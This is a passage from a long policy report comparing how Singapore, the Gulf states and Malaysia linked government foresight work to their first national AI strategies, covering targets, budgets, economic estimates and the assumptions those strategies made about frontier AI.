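| Smart cities and estates | Municipal services | Handle residents' reports by chatbot and predict when estates need maintenance |
| Healthcare | Chronic disease | Screen diabetic patients' eye scans and predict who is at risk of complications |
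| Education | Personalised learning | Mark English work automatically and adapt lessons to each pupil |
| Safety and security | Border clearance | Extend automated immigration clearance to all travellers |

The government also aimed to train 25,000 professionals in basic AI programming and implementation by 2025. It cited more than S$500 million for AI in its research plan for 2016 to 2020, a little under 3 per cent of the plan's S$19 billion total. Part of the AI money had gone to AI Singapore, a national research and training programme launched in 2017 with up to S$150 million over five years.

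These are targets for using AI. Officials picked problems that public agencies already had and asked how AI could help, as they might have done with any new technology.

### What passed from foresight to the strategy

The strategy was clearly linked to Smart Nation. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, also part of the Prime Minister's Office, published it under the subtitle *Advancing Our Smart Nation Journey* and housed the new National AI Office, which would coordinate the work. Several projects continued existing work. Researchers in Singapore had already developed SELENA+, the system for reading eye scans, and Smart Nation had covered transport, health and housing from the start.

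The documented links to foresight are less direct. In July 2015 the Centre for Strategic Futures brought the economist Mariana Mazzucato to meet the agencies setting the S$19 billion research plan, which later paid for AI. According to the Centre, they discussed the state's role in innovation. A year later the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning office and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an online competition for ideas on how global trends could affect Smart Nation, a programme that ministers had already chosen.

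If the Centre influenced policy, it most likely did so on AI governance. It began discussions on the ethics and governance of AI in 2016, later invited policymakers to a roundtable, and held its workshop in September 2018. Singapore's regulators published a model framework for companies using AI in January 2019, and the government made trustworthy AI one of the supports of its strategy. This sequence is consistent with influence, but Kong and colleagues mention the framework without claiming that the Centre contributed to it.

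No document appears to connect any of the five projects, the training target or the budget to a scenario, a card or a scanned issue. This is weaker evidence against any influence in Singapore than it would be in Korea, because the Korean survey produces numbered lists that a researcher can compare with a plan, while Singapore's Centre works largely through private conversations, which could influence officials without leaving a record. Still, if the Centre's AI work had strongly shaped the strategy, the projects should address some of its main concerns, but none of the five deals with inequality, lost jobs or reliance on foreign suppliers.

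Foresight had more influence on policy for driverless vehicles. The transport ministry's futures unit studied the technology, helped write the plans for introducing it and ran the secretariat of the national committee on the subject, so its staff did not have to persuade another department to read their work.

### Whether the habit matters more than the scenarios

People who have worked in Singapore's system tend to defend it on other grounds. One former head of the Centre wrote that continuous attention to change was "far more valuable" than its reports, and that people who learn to think about the future do not lose the habit. Peter Ong, who helped write the 1997 scenarios and later led the civil service, said the process had shaped for two decades how he and his colleagues framed issues. The Centre has tried to spread the habit. Since 2010 one deputy secretary in each ministry has been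 responsible for futures work, and more than a hundred officers a year take the Centre's courses.

A good argument for this view is that a strategy based on one scenario will date quickly, but an official who keeps looking for evidence against the current plan can correct it several times. The automation study, which began with a routine scan and a vote, is an example. The Centre for Strategic Futures' later handbook is more cautious about separating process from product. It treats them as dependent on each other, which makes sense because people need something definite to argue about.

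The claim is hard to test because almost any outcome is compatible with it. Defenders of foresight can credit it when officials anticipate an event and, when officials miss one, can reply, as Ong did in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2012* (2012), that studying the future "does not eliminate surprises". Most of the testimony comes from people who ran the programme or were trained in it. Singapore's government is also small, well funded and led by a party that has been in office since before independence, and any of these could explain its long-term planning even if scenarios contributed nothing.

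Ministries set up their futures units in different years, so a researcher with access to the files could partly test the units' effect by checking whether each ministry began to revise policies or notice problems earlier after its unit opened, compared with ministries that did not yet have one. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

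## Foresight offices and AI visions in the Gulf, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the United Arab Emirates made planning for the future compulsory in every government department, whereas Singapore's foresight unit tries to persuade ministries to do it. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and, like Saudi Arabia and Qatar, wrote a national AI strategy. Officials in all three Gulf countries started from a goal and planned towards it, and none of the three strategies cites a government foresight exercise.

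### A duty for every department

On 28 September 2016 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, approved the UAE Strategy for the Future, also known as the Future Foresight Strategy. According to the UAE Cabinet's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches ‘UAE Strategy for the Future’*, each department had to appoint a director for future planning, write scenarios for its field and turn them into projects. Ministers would present their findings at Cabinet meetings. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Future would coordinate the work and track progress, and Sheikh Mohammed would personally check how committed each department was. The plan's three stages covered the years to 2021, 2021 to 2026, and the years after. Its long list of subjects included food security, happiness, and "technology and smart software", but had no separate entry for AI.

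The ministry also offered help to departments. In 2017 the government opened an online platform with foresight tools and references, according to the UAE government's *Future foresight in the UAE*, and it agreed to host four annual meetings of the World Economic Forum's expert councils on the future. Gulf News' *UAE strategy ensures all sectors are ready for the future* reports that 120 government employees graduated from one foresight training course.

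Since 2019 the Prime Minister's Office has also scored public bodies on their readiness for the future, as part of a wider model for rating government performance. Drawing on her work as a foresight manager in Dubai, Krafft reports in *Building a Future-Proof Nation* that large bodies often have full-time foresight teams, and that the Dubai police run a successful centre of their own. Smaller bodies often hire consultants to meet the requirement. Many score well, she writes, without using foresight consistently in their decisions.

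This is one practitioner's view, but *Understanding scenario planning in the public sector* (2022), a doctoral study of the Abu Dhabi government, describes similar difficulties. Senior leaders strongly supported scenario planning and officials valued it, but departments lacked the expertise, time and money to do it well. An order ensures that departments write scenarios, but not that anyone consults them when making decisions. Singapore's approach has the opposite weakness, since ministries there can decline to take part.

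### What the foresight bodies publish

The federal ministry and the Dubai Future Foundation, which belongs to the emirate of Dubai, have produced most of the UAE's published foresight on technology. Mohammad Al Gergawi was both the federal minister and the foundation's managing director.

In October 2017 the ministry published *Future Outlook*, a book of 100 trends to 2050 written with the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, a Danish think tank. The team used horizon scanning, expert advice and desk research to collect more than 250 trends. Experts then merged overlapping trends in workshops and cut the list to 100. The team wrote up each trend with data and examples, and specialists reviewed the text and added short notes for policymakers.

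The book gives each trend a single expected course, although the ministry says the trends are not predictions and that accuracy matters less than a flexible view of the long term. For example, it describes private spaceflight as likely to remain a niche industry for decades, and its timeline has blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, becoming mainstream in capital markets by 2025. An official could learn which developments the book presents as likely, but would find few alternatives to test a policy against. Several of the trends concern AI, including its use in government, its ethics and its effect on jobs.

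The Dubai Future Foundation has published forecasts more openly. In January 2017 its training arm, the Dubai Future Academy, released 112 predictions prepared with 21 experts from organisations including NASA and MIT. The foundation's *The United Arab Emirates Releases Global State of the Future Report* predicted that AI would play a major role on company boards by 2042 and that machines would commit most crimes by 2040. It also predicted that the James Webb space telescope would launch in 2018 and that the first hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules in low-pressure tubes, could be in place by 2020. The telescope launched in December 2021, and no commercial hyperloop had opened by 2020.

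Two misses do not discredit 112 forecasts, but these are harder to use than Korea's. The panel was very small, and the foundation announced single dates without the range of expert opinion behind them. The announcement also gives two dates, 2020 and 2025, for when about a fifth of households would run on solar power.

A follow-up, the Dubai Future Academy's *Future Foresights* (2018), contained more advice. The academy interviewed technology experts and officials from Dubai's departments about the next 20 to 30 years in seven sectors, and suggested what governments could do to support each technology. For example, it recommended public investment in reusable rockets to make space travel cheaper.

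An opinion piece in The National (2022), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, criticized trend reports in general for listing isolated facts without enough thought about what they mean. That criticism fits the 2017 predictions better than the foundation's work as a whole. ESCWA, the United Nations commission for western Asia, credits the foundation with turning its scanning into pilot projects and policy advice, including advice on self-driving transport.

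### Planning backwards from 2071

In 2017 the UAE also announced Centennial 2071, a plan to make it the best country in the world by the hundredth anniversary of its founding. In a vision like this, leaders set the goal and officials reason backwards to work out what has to happen in each earlier decade, much as the Dubai Future Foundation does with new technologies.

Dubai decided that a quarter of all journeys should be autonomous by 2030, and then had to arrange the rules, roads and contracts needed to meet that target. A Delphi survey would instead have asked experts when driverless taxis would be safe enough for the city. A scenario team would have asked what the city should do if the taxis arrived ten years late, or if foreign manufacturers refused to sell them.

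A government can use both approaches by setting a goal and then testing it against several possible futures. The UAE had required this on paper in 2016, when it told departments to base their plans on scenarios. The AI strategy was an early opportunity to do so.

### The UAE's AI minister and 2031 strategy

In October 2017, the same month the ministry published its 100 trends, the government launched an AI strategy and made Omar Al Olama its first minister of state for AI. It announced the strategy's main elements in February 2018. The full text, *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, seems to date from late 2018, because it describes a 2019 summit as still to come. The government set eight objectives and aimed to make the UAE one of the world's leading nations in AI by 2031, as a step towards Centennial 2071.

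| Objective | Example of a planned measure |
|---|---|
| Build a reputation as a destination for AI | A national "UAI" brand, with a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI |
| Make priority sectors more competitive | Pilot projects in energy, transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity |
| Develop a network of AI businesses | Support for start-ups and incentives for foreign firms |
| Use AI in government services | A council with members from all seven emirates to find uses |
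| Attract and train talent | AI courses for about 2,000 science and engineering graduates a year, a third of the total |
| Bring in research capability | A virtual national AI institute and visits by leading researchers |
| Provide data and infrastructure | A data-sharing programme with common standards |
| Ensure good governance | A review of national rules and work with France on an international AI panel |

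Al Olama wrote that the government had consulted companies, politicians and AI experts around the world. Four of the strategy's eighteen reference notes cite a 2018 McKinsey study of jobs in the Middle East. None cites the ministry's 100 trends or the Dubai Future Academy's predictions. The text mentions many possible scenarios for AI in the UAE but does not describe any. As in Korea and Singapore, no document appears to connect the foresight work to the strategy.

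### Where the AED 335 billion came from

The strategy's best-known number is an economic gain of up to AED 335 billion, about $91 billion. Officials calculated it themselves, starting with the output of each industry in the UAE's national accounts. They reviewed existing uses of AI to judge how much each industry could gain from the technology of the day, assumed that every industry would automate as far as it could, and added up the gains. Finance, professional and other services appear to account for the largest share, at AED 103 billion, followed by oil and other resources at AED 86 billion.

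The total equalled a 26 per cent rise in output, which implies a starting point of about AED 1,290 billion, roughly the size of the UAE's economy at the time. It is therefore an upper limit on how much larger the economy would have been if it had automated everything possible at once. The calculation includes no date or estimate of how quickly firms would adopt AI, but Al Olama's foreword places the figure beside the goal for 2031, where it reads like a forecast for that year. The government did not publish the gain it assumed from each use of AI, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

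Officials also used the numbers to choose sectors, in one case on weak grounds. They cited a potential AED 136 billion in services and trade as an important reason for making tourism a priority. That amount matches the combined gains for finance, professional and other services (AED 103 billion) and retail (AED 33 billion), so most or all of it probably lies outside tourism. They argued that AI developed for tourists could spread to other businesses that serve customers.

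The strategy also cites an estimate by PwC, a consultancy, that AI would add AED 353 billion to the UAE's GDP by 2030, or 13.6 per cent. This is close to the government's figure in dirhams, but the two do not confirm each other. The government's figure is about twice as large relative to the economy, because PwC measured against a 2030 economy that it expected to be about twice the size of the one used for the government's figure. The strategy itself calls the similarity almost a coincidence.

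For *US$320 billion by 2030?*, which covers the whole region, PwC estimated how far AI would raise workers' productivity and improve products, then put the results into a model of the economy that held everything else constant. It warned that oil prices, trade policy or financial crises could hide the effect in actual growth figures. On the same page, PwC offered to help governments and companies plan for AI, so it had a commercial interest in a large estimate. Its later study of the region, *Strategic AI adoption and climate resilience could add US$232 billion*, used three scenarios for 2035 and reported the gap between the best and the worst, which is more useful to a planner than a single total.

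Officials warned that McKinsey's estimate that machines could do 43 per cent of existing work activities in the UAE could be wrong because it relied on American job descriptions, as Singapore's study of automation also did. They gave no such warning about the possible gain of AED 335 billion, which needed one more because it assumed complete automation. The strategy also quotes a forecast that the whole Middle East and Africa would spend about AED 420 million on AI in 2021, roughly one eight-hundredth of the gain officials thought possible in the UAE alone.

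### Saudi Arabia's targets

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published its *National Strategy for Data & AI* in October 2020. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the authority, which is also responsible for carrying out the strategy. Under the three-stage plan, Saudi Arabia would use AI to meet national priorities by 2025, build an advantage in a few specialised areas by 2030, and then become a leading exporter of data and AI products.

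SDAIA wanted 40 per cent of the workforce to have basic data and AI skills by 2030. It also aimed for 15,000 specialists, 5,000 experts, about 300 start-ups and a place among the top 20 countries for AI publications. It sought SAR 75 billion (about $20 billion) in investment, including SAR 30 billion from abroad. At the launch, the authority's president added a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*.

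SDAIA did not explain how it arrived at any of these numbers. It chose five sectors (education, government, healthcare, energy and transport) using Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan for reducing its reliance on oil, together with economic and budget data and unnamed "AI thought leadership reports". Consultancies and technology companies often use that phrase for reports they publish to attract clients, so their projections may have influenced the choice.

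These sources include no foresight exercise. SDAIA has a unit called Estishraf, an Arabic word for looking ahead, but the strategy describes its job as drawing insights from government data to support decisions. Such analysis can show which clinics are overcrowded now, but is less helpful for judging what AI might be able to do in ten years.

A week or so after the launch, Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) said that the strategy gave little concrete detail about implementation. The lack of reasoning behind the strategy's targets is as serious a problem. If SDAIA had explained that it needed 15,000 specialists because each large hospital and ministry would employ a certain number, officials could revise the target when AI changed how those organisations worked. Without an explanation, they cannot tell which developments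 should lead them to change it.

### Qatar's blueprint from a research institute

Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, drafted Qatar's AI strategy as advice to the country's leaders and released it in February 2019. The transport and communications minister adopted it as national policy that October. According to Gulf Times, he described it as the first strategy of its kind that a government had developed with a research institute.

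QCRI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019) has six pillars: education, data, employment, business, research and ethics. It makes recommendations but sets almost no numerical targets. The strategy calls for Qatar to produce excellent AI in fields where it has an advantage, such as Arabic language processing and gas, and to be a well-informed buyer of AI in other fields. It also suggests that small countries pool their data, because none has enough alone.

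The paper acknowledged that migrant labour often costs less than an AI system, which discourages firms from adopting AI. It also warned that 23 per cent of working Qatari men and 28 per cent of working Qatari women held clerical jobs, the kind most exposed to automation. This analysis describes present conditions, using a 2016 labour survey and the same Oxford research that Singapore had used.

Chauhan's *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar*, a summary from the institute's AI centre, lists a task force to study how AI would affect the country's workers, which could have become a foresight exercise. The strategy's employment recommendations instead call for financial incentives and training. The closest it comes to scenario planning is a proposal to use AI simulations to prepare for disruptions to the food supply, a pressing concern after Saudi Arabia closed its land border with Qatar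 in 2017.

### The case for a fixed goal, and against it

Much of what a national AI plan promises depends on the government's own choices. No Delphi panel could say in 2020 how many AI specialists Saudi Arabia would have in 2030, because that depended largely on what the state would pay for. Ministries can also learn from a dated goal what their colleagues are working towards, and foreign investors can see that the government intends to continue. Such a goal can also lead to quick action. In the summer after Al Olama's appointment, more than 5,000 UAE residents took part in an AI training camp. The case for dated goals is stronger in a state-owned economy, because a ruler who controls the largest companies as well as the ministries can direct both towards the same end. Qatar's strategy is the most fully reasoned of the three, but few of its recommendations have a deadline and none has a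 budget, so it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

Progress towards a fixed goal does not show whether the goal is right. Saudi officials can count start-ups, trained workers and specialists, and they could meet every target even if AI had meanwhile begun to do the work those specialists trained to do. Planning backwards from a goal also draws attention to the steps a government controls and away from things it does not, such as how fast AI improves and whether foreign companies will keep selling it.

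For the fifth edition of its annual report on future opportunities, the Dubai Future Foundation consulted more than 180 experts but worked from five long-term assumptions, one of which was that "global interdependencies will remain". The UAE buys its most advanced chips and models abroad, so the terms of that interdependence are among the largest uncertainties it faces, as the American order restricting Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. Singapore's scenario writers would probably have varied those terms between scenarios.

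Officials may also find it hard to question a goal that their ruler has announced. The UAE's strategy ends with Sheikh Mohammed's statement that the word "impossible" is for "the lazy and the weak". This may motivate people who are building something, but scenario planning needs people who are willing to say that the plan could fail.

UAE officials expected their priority sectors to change, and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA planned a new strategy for after 2030. But neither government named an event that would lead it to reconsider sooner, such as a supplier cutting off access or a sudden advance in what AI could do.

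## Malaysia's foresight agency and its AI roadmap, to 2021

Published documents connect Malaysia's first AI plan, unlike the Korean, Singaporean and Gulf plans, to a national foresight study. The connection came through the Academy of Sciences Malaysia, the national science academy, rather than the agency that specialises in foresight. The study's main contribution to the AI plan was a list of economic sectors, most of which the government had already chosen.

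### An agency run jointly with industry

The Malaysian Industry-Government Group for High Technology (MIGHT) is a think tank that has advised the government on high-technology industries since 1993. It has two chairs, one from government and one from industry, and the prime minister is its patron. Companies, universities and public agencies join by invitation. MIGHT belonged to the Prime Minister's Department until 2018, when it moved to the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI).

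MIGHT's foresight programme, myForesight, grew out of a technology roadmapping exercise that led to a national foresight study for MOSTI, according to Mallek in *Steering Malaysia into the Distant Horizon*. MIGHT launched the programme publicly in June 2012 as the Malaysian Foresight Institute, with support from the state oil company Petronas. By then its staff had contributed to industry plans for shipbuilding and rail, according to MyForesight's *MIGHT Launches Malaysian Foresight Institute to Strengthen Country's Planning Methodology* (2012). MIGHT still publishes reports on shipbuilding and aerospace. For a recent one, its staff spent most of a year visiting shipyards, which is a good way to learn what an industry can do now but less useful for learning about its future.

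The programme explores possible futures for policymakers and teaches other organisations to do the same. For its 2022 horizon-scanning report, MIGHT used research, interviews and consultations to choose 50 early signs of change that could matter to Malaysia by 2030. It sorted them into social, technological, environmental, economic and political groups of ten and listed each group alphabetically. The order therefore does not show which signs are most urgent, whereas British scanners rank theirs by likelihood and expected impact.

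MIGHT also teaches a ten-step version of scenario planning that includes "wind-tunnelling", or testing policies against the scenarios. In early 2024, MIGHT brought together 38 participants, mostly from ministries, to review national policies this way for the effects of climate change and an ageing population. MIGHT and the United Nations Development Programme published the resulting study that July, before the government wrote its next five-year plan. The same year, MIGHT trained staff from Petronas, the national electricity company and the Health Ministry, as well as 38 people from Qatari organisations.

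### The Academy's matrix

The Academy of Sciences Malaysia began a study of emerging technologies in 2015, as part of a larger project on what the country could be like in 2050. The study identified 95 technologies and placed them in three periods: the present (2015 to 2020), the probable future (2021 to 2035) and the possible future (2036 to 2050).

In 2020 the Academy and researchers at Monash University Malaysia grouped the 95 technologies under ten headings and used patents, research papers and global trends to judge which areas mattered most. They then set the ten groups against ten parts of the economy and society, such as energy, health and education. The result, the Academy of Sciences Malaysia's *10-10 Malaysian Science, Technology, Innovation and Economy (MySTIE) Framework* (2020), is a matrix of 100 cells, each covering what one group of technologies could do for one sector.

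One cell combines agriculture and forestry with "advanced intelligence systems", the heading that covers most of AI. Malaysian farming relied heavily on manual labour, and the country imported much of its food. The researchers suggested precision farming, in which a farmer uses aerial data from drones to decide which parts of a field need water or fertiliser. This was a "catch-up" technology, meaning one that already existed. It also needs fast mobile networks and data analysis, so it belongs in three cells. For the longer term, they listed "leap-frogging" technologies, including swarms of drones that people would control through brain-computer interfaces.

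An idea in a cell is only a candidate for funding. To choose priorities, the Academy applied four tests:

- whether an area could lift the economy and benefit society widely
- how ready its infrastructure, skills, rules and funding were
- whether it suited Malaysia's strengths and needs
- whether the benefits would spread to other sectors and communities.

After a series of consultations, the National Science Council approved 30 priority areas in July 2020, three for each sector. Those for agriculture and forestry included premium tropical fruit and high-value seafood. On this logic, a ministry would fund farm drones if they helped Malaysia sell better fruit, not for their own sake. AI is not one of the 30 areas, although several would use it.

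The Academy listed the tests without showing how each candidate scored, so outsiders cannot check why tropical fruit qualified and other candidates did not. Sunway University's *10-10 MySTIE 2.0* reports that the framework became part of the government's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 and has since guided major national grant schemes. Sunway's researchers helped develop the framework, so they have an interest in its success.

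### Who wrote the AI roadmap

MOSTI was responsible for the AI plan but gave most of the writing to Universiti Teknologi Malaysia. *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021) lists twelve authors, nine of them from the university. The other three came from a Saudi university, the AI company Seeloz and PIKOM, which represents the technology industry. Because of the pandemic, the team did all its work online, including a conference, focus groups and public meetings.

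To judge Malaysia's position, the team started with existing comparisons. The consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked the country 28th in the world for government readiness to use AI, second in South-East Asia after Singapore. A 2018 study for Microsoft had found Malaysian organisations behind the Asia-Pacific average in every area it measured, especially data and investment.

The team then ran its own survey in 2021 and received 173 valid replies, 77 from companies, 66 from government bodies and most of the rest from universities. Of these organisations, 47.5 per cent had no AI committee or task force, and 58.2 per cent had no rules or ethical framework for AI. Respondents employed 668 people in six kinds of AI and data work and wanted 1,669 by 2025. These hiring plans were the survey's main forward-looking content, and it did not cover what AI might be able to do by 2025.

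The clearest gap was in government. The authors wrote that ministries and agencies planned most AI work separately, which wasted money and staff.

### Strategies, principles and targets

The roadmap has six strategies, and almost every measure under them has a numerical target, a responsible ministry and a deadline.

| Strategy | Examples of targets for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Governance | A central AI unit; data sharing in all ministries and agencies |
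| Research | Ten centres of excellence; 20 postgraduate scholarships |
| Digital infrastructure | 80 per cent of organisations and small firms (875,000 firms) using cloud computing for AI |
| Skills | 87,500 educators competent in AI; 50,000 workers retrained |
| Public awareness and adoption | 8,000 people at awareness programmes; incentives for 2,000 small firms |
| Innovation ecosystem | Eleven consortia, each running a national AI project |

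Many of the targets count activity. Officials could meet one by producing 260 podcasts, even if nobody listened. The sums were also small. The innovation strategy had a budget of RM60.4 million, about $15 million, with another RM25 million proposed for AI research. Singapore's first strategy had cited more than S$500 million for AI.

The main economic target was to raise the annual rate of GDP growth by at least 30 per cent, not to make the economy 30 per cent larger. The roadmap used McKinsey's data, as Korean officials had done, and added 1.2 percentage points from AI to expected growth of 4.4 per cent a year. That would bring growth to 5.6 per cent, an increase of about 27 per cent in the rate.

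The roadmap also proposed seven principles of responsible AI: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. The first six closely follow principles that Microsoft, a contributor to the roadmap, had already published. Fairness, for instance, means that a system advising on loans should treat people in similar financial circumstances alike.

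The roadmap called for Malaysia to specialise in AI for supply chains, and four of the eleven national projects dealt with them. The reasons given were sensible, since the economy depends on manufacturing, plantations, trade and two of the region's five largest ports. However, Seeloz sells supply-chain software, and the roadmap praised it as an emerging global leader in the field. An independent team might have made the same choice, but its recommendation would have been easier to trust.

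Another project would have used AI to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The first results from the eleven projects were due in 2022 or 2023, but Malaysia had vaccinated the great majority of its adults by the end of 2021. Even a brief discussion of how the pandemic might develop could have exposed this timing problem.

### What the roadmap took from foresight

The Academy had a seat on the roadmap's technical committee, and the science minister's foreword presented the roadmap as aligned with the 10-10 framework. The roadmap used the framework's ten sectors and took four of its five priority areas for projects from them. The fifth, public services, is not in the framework. There is therefore a documented path from the 2015 study of technologies, through the matrix, to the AI roadmap.

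Foresight played a smaller part by the time of the AI roadmap. The Academy's study of the future supplied the technologies in the matrix, while the sectors came mainly from existing ministry priority lists. Because AI had already been chosen as the roadmap's technology, the sectors were the more useful part of the matrix. The earlier study may have helped put AI on the national agenda, but none of the roadmap's targets appear to depend on the study's three periods or on any view of how AI would develop.

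MIGHT had an even smaller part in the roadmap. It is not listed among the authors, technical committee, contributing organisations or participants. It could have helped, since its facilitators had worked on a two-day workshop about the future of health care in August 2020, according to the United Nations University (UNU-IIGH) publication *Future Healthcare of Malaysia*. MOSTI also had a foresight division, but a different division oversaw the roadmap, though colleagues in the ministry may have talked informally.

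The AI roadmap scheduled foresight work for after its sectors, projects and targets had been chosen. The new central AI unit would begin by setting up a foresight committee, with members from MIGHT and MOSTI's foresight division, to scan for new developments. Officials would also carry out a foresight study in 2021 and 2022 to guide research funding. This order makes some sense because MOSTI promised to keep revising the roadmap.

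MIGHT has since written its own AI scenarios, four of which Razali (2026) presented in *Shaping a Nation's RDI Ecosystem in the Age of AI*. In "Dependent AI", a few powerful companies or states control the technology. In "Democratic AI", it is open and widely shared. In "Regulated AI", it develops under strict rules, and in "Sovereign AI", countries rely on their own data, models and computing. The 2021 authors did not explore the question raised by "Dependent AI" of what happens if Malaysia relies on AI that others own and control.

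Razali concluded that countries should combine the best features of three scenarios and avoid the dependent one. This treats the scenarios as choices, although Malaysia cannot control whether a few foreign companies will dominate AI. A stricter test would be to identify which Malaysian policies would still work if they did.

### What Malaysia had delivered by 2025

Most of the evidence on delivery consists of officials' lists of what they started. Ahmad (2026), MOSTI's most senior civil servant, apparently writing in 2025, reported in *AI Governance and Innovation* that more than 220,000 educators had gained AI-related skills, two and a half times the target. The ministry did not define those skills in either document, so the number may include people who took only a short introductory course. Ahmad also reported that more than 9,000 civil servants had attended training in AI and blockchain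 in 2024.

MOSTI also turned the seven principles into voluntary national guidelines for AI users, policymakers and developers, released in September 2024. Other results include a consortium linking universities, companies and government, and a test site where start-ups and researchers can try out AI products. Sharef's *Advancing with AI at the fore* adds that a government-funded AI faculty opened in May 2024 at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, which had led the writing of the roadmap. The government raised AI funding for research universities from RM20 million in 2024 to RM50 million in 2025.

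Neither Ahmad nor Sharef gives results for the eleven consortia, the 50,000 retrained workers or small firms' use of cloud computing. Ahmad names three continuing obstacles: incompatible government data systems, too few AI specialists in the civil service, and public distrust. The first two were already in the roadmap in 2021.

Accounts also differ on who monitored the work. Sharef reports that MOSTI gave the task to a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee. In the OECD policy database entry *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), Malaysia's official contact instead named the central AI unit that the roadmap had proposed, along with annual assessments of economic impact. The entry contains no results from either.

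### Several foresight bodies and several ministries

By 2021 Malaysia had foresight staff in MIGHT, the Academy and MOSTI, and a university chair in foresight. The UK government's 2021 case study of Malaysia found limited success in making foresight a routine part of government, and its interviewees wanted a dedicated unit. The study gave Malaysia three out of five for impact and gave Canada and Finland five each, although the Academy's website describes it as a showcase of best practice.

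Having several bodies also gave foresight work some protection from changes of government. In 2017 the government began a national consultation, led by the Youth and Sports Ministry, on the country's future to 2050. The government that took office in 2018 ended the consultation, but the Academy's work on 2050 continued and became the basis of the 10-10 framework. A single foresight unit close to the prime minister would have had more influence, but the new government might have closed it too.

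Responsibility for AI was just as scattered. In 2021 the Economic Planning Unit, part of the Prime Minister's Department, published a digital economy plan and a policy on new industrial technologies, both of which overlapped with MOSTI's roadmap. The roadmap proposed that the central AI unit settle all AI matters in government while answering to the science minister. A unit under one minister would have had difficulty overruling the others. The government created a National AI Office in 2024 and put it under the new Ministry of Digital.

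Ahmad responds to concerns about coordination by saying that the two ministries work "hand in hand". He says MOSTI handles research, skills and infrastructure readiness, the Ministry of Digital brings digital services and infrastructure into use, and joint councils keep their plans consistent. This division is clear for research but less clear for infrastructure and ethical standards, since he gives both ministries a role in each.

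## What the first AI strategies assumed about frontier AI

Governments began using the term "frontier AI" only around 2023, and the strategies of 2017 to 2021 have no section on it. Officials planning to 2030 still had to make assumptions about what the most capable AI would be able to do, what it would need and who would sell it. In the table, "stated" means that officials wrote the assumption down, "implied" means that their plan would make little sense without it, and "silent" means that they did not address the subject.

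| Strategy | Narrow tools or general systems? | Scarcest input | Best systems for sale to anyone? | First rank, and by when? | What safety meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2018 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Data and talent (stated) | Yes (implied) | World leader by 2031 (stated) | Ethics and regulation (stated) |
| Qatar, 2019 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Talent and data (implied) | Yes (implied) | "Critical player", no date (stated) | Ethics (stated) |
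| Singapore, 2019 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Talent (stated) | Yes (implied) | Leader in developing and using AI by 2030 (stated) | Public trust (stated) |
| South Korea, 2019 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Data, talent and compute (stated) | Silent | 95 per cent of the American level by 2030 (stated) | Ethics and misuse, with a kill switch (stated) |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Data and skills (stated) | Yes (implied) | Leading exporter after 2030 (stated) | Ethics and data protection (stated) |
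| Malaysia, 2021 | Tools for sectors (implied) | Data and skills (stated) | Yes (implied) | World leader in AI for supply chains (stated) | Principles of responsible AI (stated) |

### One tool for each job

All six governments expected AI to spread through the whole economy, which is easy to confuse with expecting AI to become general. Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* called AI "a general purpose technology" and compared it to electricity. Economists use the phrase for an invention that finds uses in almost every industry. A general-purpose AI model is a single system that can do many kinds of work, such as translating a contract and then correcting a computer program. AI can spread through an economy without such a model if engineers build a separate system for each job.

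Singapore planned to build a separate AI system for each task. Its officials described machine learning as an algorithm getting better at "a particular task" by learning from data. For each national project, a team would define a problem, build and test an algorithm for it, and then deploy it widely. One system would learn to mark English essays and another to screen travellers at the border.

The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used the boldest language. It predicted that AI would replace mental labour as machines had replaced physical labour, and noted that experts disagreed about whether this would lead to utopia or dystopia. Its "AI+X" programme, where X stands for an industry, came with estimates for each sector in 2022. For example, traffic congestion would fall by 10 per cent, and doctors would diagnose early dementia with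 95 per cent accuracy. The strategy also planned research into "next-generation AI", including systems that learn from little data or explain their decisions. One item, "AI with applied learning", may have meant AI that applies what it has learned to new problems, but the strategy did not explain the term.

According to HBKU, the head of the institute that wrote Qatar's strategy also spoke of an "AI+X Future" in which AI would affect almost every important activity. The UAE government hoped that its pilot projects would keep policy debates from falling into "implausible science fiction". Pilots help show what existing AI can do, but they help little in judging what AI might do ten years later.

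The assumption that every use of AI needs its own system suited ministries, which can commission a system that reads eye scans and check whether it works. It also led officials to expect shortages of data and engineers, because a country would need data about every use and engineers to build every system.

### Data, talent and compute

The UAE government wrote that "the oil of the future is data", and SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, called data "the oil of the 21st century". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because data is less interchangeable than oil. A hospital's scans, for example, are of no use for planning freight. The UAE had published only 537 open datasets, against 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada. One of the UAE's eight objectives promised data and "supporting infrastructure", but both programmes under it dealt with storing and sharing data,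 and neither set a target for computing power.

Singapore's officials named talent as the "critical bottleneck". They also thought that the technology was often ready before organisations were, and that redesigning processes and rules around it was the harder job. Smart Nation Singapore also included S$200 million over five years for faster networks and supercomputers. Computing capacity would rise from 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) to between 15 and 20. Officials justified the money mostly as support for fundamental research, and the descriptions of the five national projects do not mention a need for it.

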